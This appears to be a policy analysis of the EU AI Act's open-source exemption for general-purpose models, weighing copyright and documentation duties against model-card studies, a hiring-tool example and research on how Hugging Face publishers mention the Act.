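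The most sensible reading is that the developer is responsible for the model as it released it. The commitment covers signatories' own models, and the words "appropriate and proportionate" allow for the limits of open release. But this reading isn't explicit in the Code, and an open-source developer might reasonably want more certainty before signing. The Commission has announced a study of technologies that prevent, detect and remove infringing content, and plans to use the results in implementing Measure 1.4.

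### How much of the policy the public can see

COMMUNIA's main regret is that providers need not publish their copyright policies. The second draft would have required providers to publish information about their policies and how they respect opt-outs. The final text only encourages signatories to publish a summary of the policy. COMMUNIA calls this a "missed opportunity" because rightholders would have learned more from the policies than from the training-content summary alone.

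The criticism is fair for the policy as a whole, but COMMUNIA overstates it when it writes that the final Code dropped all commitments to public disclosure. Measure 1.3 commits signatories to publish information about their crawlers and about how they identify and respect opt-outs, and to let rightholders receive automatic updates. The AI Office discussed this commitment with signatories on 17 July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Osborne and colleagues' guide also gets this wrong, because its table lists openness about crawling as merely encouraged. An open developer that has signed the chapter and relies on that table could miss a binding commitment.

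### Whether open developers should owe the same as everyone else

Hugging Face generally liked the direction of the copyright measures in the third draft, especially the plans for EU lists and processes to help small developers know what to respect. But it objected that a policy under EU copyright law is a particular burden for organisations that release models for open-ended use in many countries. It also complained that the third draft left unclear when the exemptions for small companies applied, whereas the second had included them explicitly.

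Complying seems fairly easy for training data, because a developer can apply one set of crawling rules to everything it collects. If those rules satisfy EU law, it needs no separate European dataset. Complying is harder for outputs, because countries differ on parody, quotation and fair use, and the developer of a downloadable model doesn't know where its users are. A recital in the final chapter says measures should be proportionate to the provider's size, but the chapter has no specific exemptions for smaller companies. These duties don't apply to models developed solely for scientific research, which are outside the Act, and Osborne and colleagues think the Act is unlikely to cover individual hobbyists.

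The Act answers the complaint about jurisdictions in Recital 106, under which every provider on the EU market should have a copyright policy, wherever it trained its model, so that none gains an advantage from weaker copyright rules elsewhere. Exempting open models would undermine this aim, because a company could release its weights under Apache 2.0, sell hosted access to the same model, and avoid the copyright duties that its closed competitors have.

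Rightholders have pressed for stricter duties throughout. In *Joint letters*, a coalition of creators and rightholders told Commission vice-president Virkkunen that the second draft had moved further from the Act's objectives on transparency and copyright. They have good reason to want open models covered, because a free licence does not help an author whose book the developer copied without permission. If the model has memorised the book, every download also spreads the memorised text.

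Hugging Face made a better argument when it noted that developers who want to document their training data may fear disproportionate legal scrutiny if others stay silent. When Blankvoort and colleagues searched in January 2026, they found four documents labelled as training-content summaries, from Hugging Face, the Apertus team, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the company Bria AI. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The AI Office could not yet fine anyone for a missing summary, so the developers that published early took on legal exposure with little to gain.

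## Whether open release does the work of documentation

The waiver is based on a premise in the AI Act's recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain the reasons for an EU law. Under Recital 102 (quoted from ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 102 Transparency obligations for general-purpose AI models under open-source license*), open-source models "should be considered to ensure high levels of transparency and openness" if the provider publishes the weights and information on the architecture and use. The legislators also expected open models to help research and economic growth, which gave them a reason for the waiver even if the premise was only roughly true.

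How well the premise holds depends on who wants the information.

### What builders and authorities lose

Companies that build on an exempt model lose little information. The European Commission's text of *Annex XII* lists eleven items that a non-exempt provider must, at a minimum, disclose to them. Ten are mostly things that an open release shows or that the provider must publish to qualify for the exemption. The training-content summary covers much of the remaining item, the data used for training and testing, so these companies mainly lack a full account of how the developer cleaned and filtered the data.

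These companies can also check the developer's claims. With the weights, they can run the model on their own cases and study its internal workings, whereas the customer of a closed model has to rely on the provider's description and on tests from outside. While the Code was being drafted, Hugging Face argued that some of the requirements were "redundant" for open-source models without systemic risk and could add to their developers' administrative burden.

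Documenting a single model is a fairly small burden. The recommended lengths in the final Model Documentation Form add up to about 3,000 words, perhaps a few days' work for someone who knows the model. Keeping the documentation up to date for every new version probably takes more work, which a three-person team that releases a dozen models a year would notice.

The open-source exemption deprives authorities of more information than it does developers who build on the models. Under the list for authorities in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI*, every non-exempt provider must record its training methods, the reasons for its main design choices, how it selected its data and looked for biases, and the computation and energy it used. Outsiders can't learn most of this from the model's weights. For example, measuring the electricity a downloaded model uses to answer a question doesn't show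 how much its training used, and finding a bias in its answers doesn't show whether the developer looked for it.

The loss is smaller for evaluation results. Article 53(1)(a) includes them in the technical documentation, but Annex XI requires a detailed account only for models with systemic risk, and the Form has no field for them. Outsiders can also run public benchmarks on an open model. But they can't learn about failures that the developer found in private tests and left out of its published description.

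Suppose a national authority investigates a hiring tool that seems to reject too many older applicants. If the tool runs on a non-exempt model, the authority can ask, through the AI Office, how the developer checked the model's data for bias. If the model is exempt, the developer must still cooperate, but it may never have recorded this, and the people who trained the model may have left.

### What model cards contain in practice

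Open developers publish much of their documentation in model cards. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026:

| Item | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
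| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The figure for safety is probably too high, because Chae and colleagues searched for safety content by keyword and their list includes common words such as "capabilities", "environment" and "availability". A card that advertises a model's coding capabilities would match their category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

They also found that a model's popularity barely predicted how many governance terms its card contained. The developer mattered much more. Meta's and Google's cards contained many such terms, while the cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. Keyword counts are a crude measure, but the result suggests that user demand alone does not lead developers to document their models well.

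Chae and colleagues identify two gaps that matter for the waiver's premise. Developers often warn that a model may produce harmful content without explaining what they tested or how the model failed. They also rarely disclose in a standard way whether they trained it on another model's outputs. A company that downloads such a model can't tell whether its refusals of certain requests come from its developer or from a closed model whose outputs it was trained on. In the EU, the training-content summary should partly close the second gap, because providers must name the AI models that generated their synthetic data.

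The paper proposes a safety card on which developers would name these upstream models, describe the safety training, and report how the model responded to harmful requests made directly, through role play, or over several turns. It also proposes standard templates for acceptable use policies and a revised Apache 2.0 licence with such a policy attached.

The safety card seems more useful than the revised licence. It would record how often a model refuses harmful requests, which the Form has no field for, so it could improve the documentation of closed models too. The revised licence could hurt open developers in Europe, where a broad policy inside the licence could disqualify a model from the exemption.

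Chae and colleagues consider the objection that people often ignore mandatory disclosures, such as privacy notices, and reply that model cards are for technically capable developers, not ordinary consumers. They also concede that developers may report selectively, and suggest outside audits and community benchmarks as a check. Open weights help with such checks because anyone can repeat the test behind a reported refusal rate.

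### What the public would learn from the paperwork

The Open Data Institute, or ODI, a British non-profit that works on trustworthy uses of data, gave three rounds of feedback on the Transparency chapter. It welcomed the final Code but criticised the chapter on several grounds:

- Signatories need not publish their documentation, so researchers, journalists and civil society groups may never see it.
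- Open text boxes for "general" descriptions let providers give sparse answers.
- The chapter does not require a machine-readable format, which would make models easier to compare.
- Providers need not give enough detail about the people who curate and annotate the data.

These criticisms apply to the whole chapter, so ending the exemption would not resolve them. An open developer would have to prepare documentation for authorities and for those who build on its model, but not for the public. In one respect the public is already better off with an exempt model, because its provider must publish information on architecture and use that a closed provider can share in confidence.

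Hugging Face also wanted more public disclosure from providers that are not exempt. It objected that the third draft reserved information about energy use, measures against personal or prohibited data, and specific evaluations for the authorities, arguing that builders need it to know where they can safely use a model and what further tests to run. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that documentation is redundant for open models. People building on open models need the same information, and while they can run evaluations themselves, they can't tell from the weights how the developer handled personal data.

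### A hiring tool built on an exempt model

Suppose a company uses an exempt language model to rank job applicants. Recruitment tools are high-risk systems under the Act. Once the postponed rules for such systems apply, the company must manage the tool's risks, document it, and make sure people can oversee it. The company is responsible for the finished system whichever model it chooses. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn these duties into 94 checklist items and 488 questions (*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, 2026).

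The table compares what the company could get from a non-exempt provider that has signed the Code with its position under Article 53 if the model is exempt:

| What the company wants | Non-exempt closed model | Exempt open model |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, formats and integration instructions | Provider must supply them | Provider must publish them |
| Whether scores differ between groups of applicants | Company can test through the provider's service | Company can test its own copy |
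| Which parts of a CV affected a score | Company can remove parts and compare scores | Same test, plus analysis of the model's internals |
| Types and sources of training data | Provider must supply them | In the public training-content summary |
| How the developer curated the data | Provider must describe it | Nobody owes a full account |
| Training methods and energy use | Normally for authorities only | Nobody owes them |
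| Answers to further questions | Within 14 days, if necessary for integration and compliance | Nobody owes them |

For example, the company could submit the same 1,000 CVs twice, changing only the applicants' names, and compare the scores. It can do this with either a hosted model or its own copy. It can keep its own copy unchanged, but the provider of a hosted model may update it, and the company would then have to test again. Punzi and colleagues list such updates among the events that could make scores inconsistent or unfair.

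Access to the weights does not make a model easy to understand. Punzi and colleagues stress that open models are opaque too, and an analysis of which words influenced a score may not give a rejected applicant a clear explanation.

Most seriously, the company loses the right to ask further questions. If the company's tests show that the model scores Portuguese CVs too low, a non-exempt provider may have to explain a known limitation, subject to protection of its trade secrets, while an exempt developer doesn't have to reply. But the documentation for non-exempt models has gaps too. Punzi and colleagues argue that builders get only high-level information, and that to assess their own compliance properly they would need the more detailed file meant for authorities.

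The exempt developer may still have duties to the company under a separate rule. In the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, paragraph 4 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model used in it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The rule exempts people who make tools and components public under a free and open-source licence, unless they release a general-purpose AI model. The waiver in Article 53(2) does not remove this duty. Read literally, the rule would require an open developer to sign an agreement with every company that puts its model into a high-risk system, including companies it has never heard of.

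In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) also reads the open-source exception as not covering general-purpose models. But he argues that the duty should arise only when the supplier has a direct contract with the company about the high-risk system. Otherwise, he says, rules for high-risk systems would spread to suppliers who don't know how others use their products. Apple and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave the project support or input, and a narrow reading of the duty would benefit suppliers like them.

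Schnurr's limit is sensible, because a developer can hardly negotiate with an anonymous downloader. Under it, a company that bought support for its hiring tool could demand help, but one that only downloaded the weights could not. The limit is not in the text of Article 25(4), though, so open developers can't yet be sure it applies. Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms. This option is risky for open developers, because a licence that bans all recruitment and medical uses might be too restrictive to qualify for the exemption.

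### What developers on Hugging Face write about the AI Act

*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) looked for signs of how developers are responding to the EU AI Act. The researchers, from the University of Passau in Germany, collected the public models, datasets and demo applications created on Hugging Face up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers. They searched about 4.2 million repository cards, along with discussions and descriptions of changes, for the Act's name, abbreviation and number. Two people classified every match by hand, agreeing on 96% before discussing the rest.

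The search found 1,394 cards that mention the Act, or 0.033% of the total, after excluding false matches, many of them from "aia", the language code for Arosi. About 81% of these cards include statements on compliance and responsibility. Some publishers state that their model complies, and others say that compliance is up to the user. The statements are usually short and focus more on who is responsible than on how anyone complies.

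Only nine cards claim that the Act, or part of it, does not apply. One publisher argued that its model was not general-purpose because its training took less than 10^23 FLOP, and treated this figure as part of the Act, though it comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest that publishers may say so little because they rely on the open-source exemption. They did not test this, for example by asking publishers or checking which models qualify. Their discussion also wrongly lists information about the model's training among the conditions for the exemption. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* includes no such condition in paragraph 2, and an earlier footnote in the study gives the conditions correctly.

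They suspect that many publishers who rely on the exemption would be wrong to do so, and cite older studies of missing documentation:

- Liang and colleagues found in 2024 that fewer than half of the models on Hugging Face had a card.
- Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that more than 70% of the datasets they audited on Hugging Face and GitHub lacked a licence.
- Stalnaker and colleagues found that only 37.8% of models on Hugging Face declared a machine-readable licence.

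The figure for model cards is out of date. In the Passau data, 66.4% of model repositories have one, although the researchers checked only whether the file exists, not whether it contains anything useful. The finding on datasets has little bearing on the exemption, which depends on the model's licence. Missing model licences are a more serious problem, because a model without one can't meet the first condition of Article 53(2). Even among the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues examined, 75 had no explicit licence.

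The 0.033% figure doesn't measure how many developers break the law. More than half of the cards belong to datasets and demo applications rather than models. Many of the model repositories hold narrow models or small fine-tunes, whose publishers have no duties under Article 53. A publisher can also describe a model's architecture, training and limitations in detail without naming the Act, and nothing in Article 53(2) requires an exempt provider to mention it. The study left out cards in languages other than English and repositories that require users to accept terms before access.

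A better test would compare the Form with the public documentation of a sample of general-purpose models that meet the exemption's conditions. The closest evidence that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite is a 2025 study by Mamirov and colleagues, who scored 100 model cards against the Act's documentation requirements for high-risk systems. The cards usually included technical details but largely lacked information on safety and on how to interpret the model.
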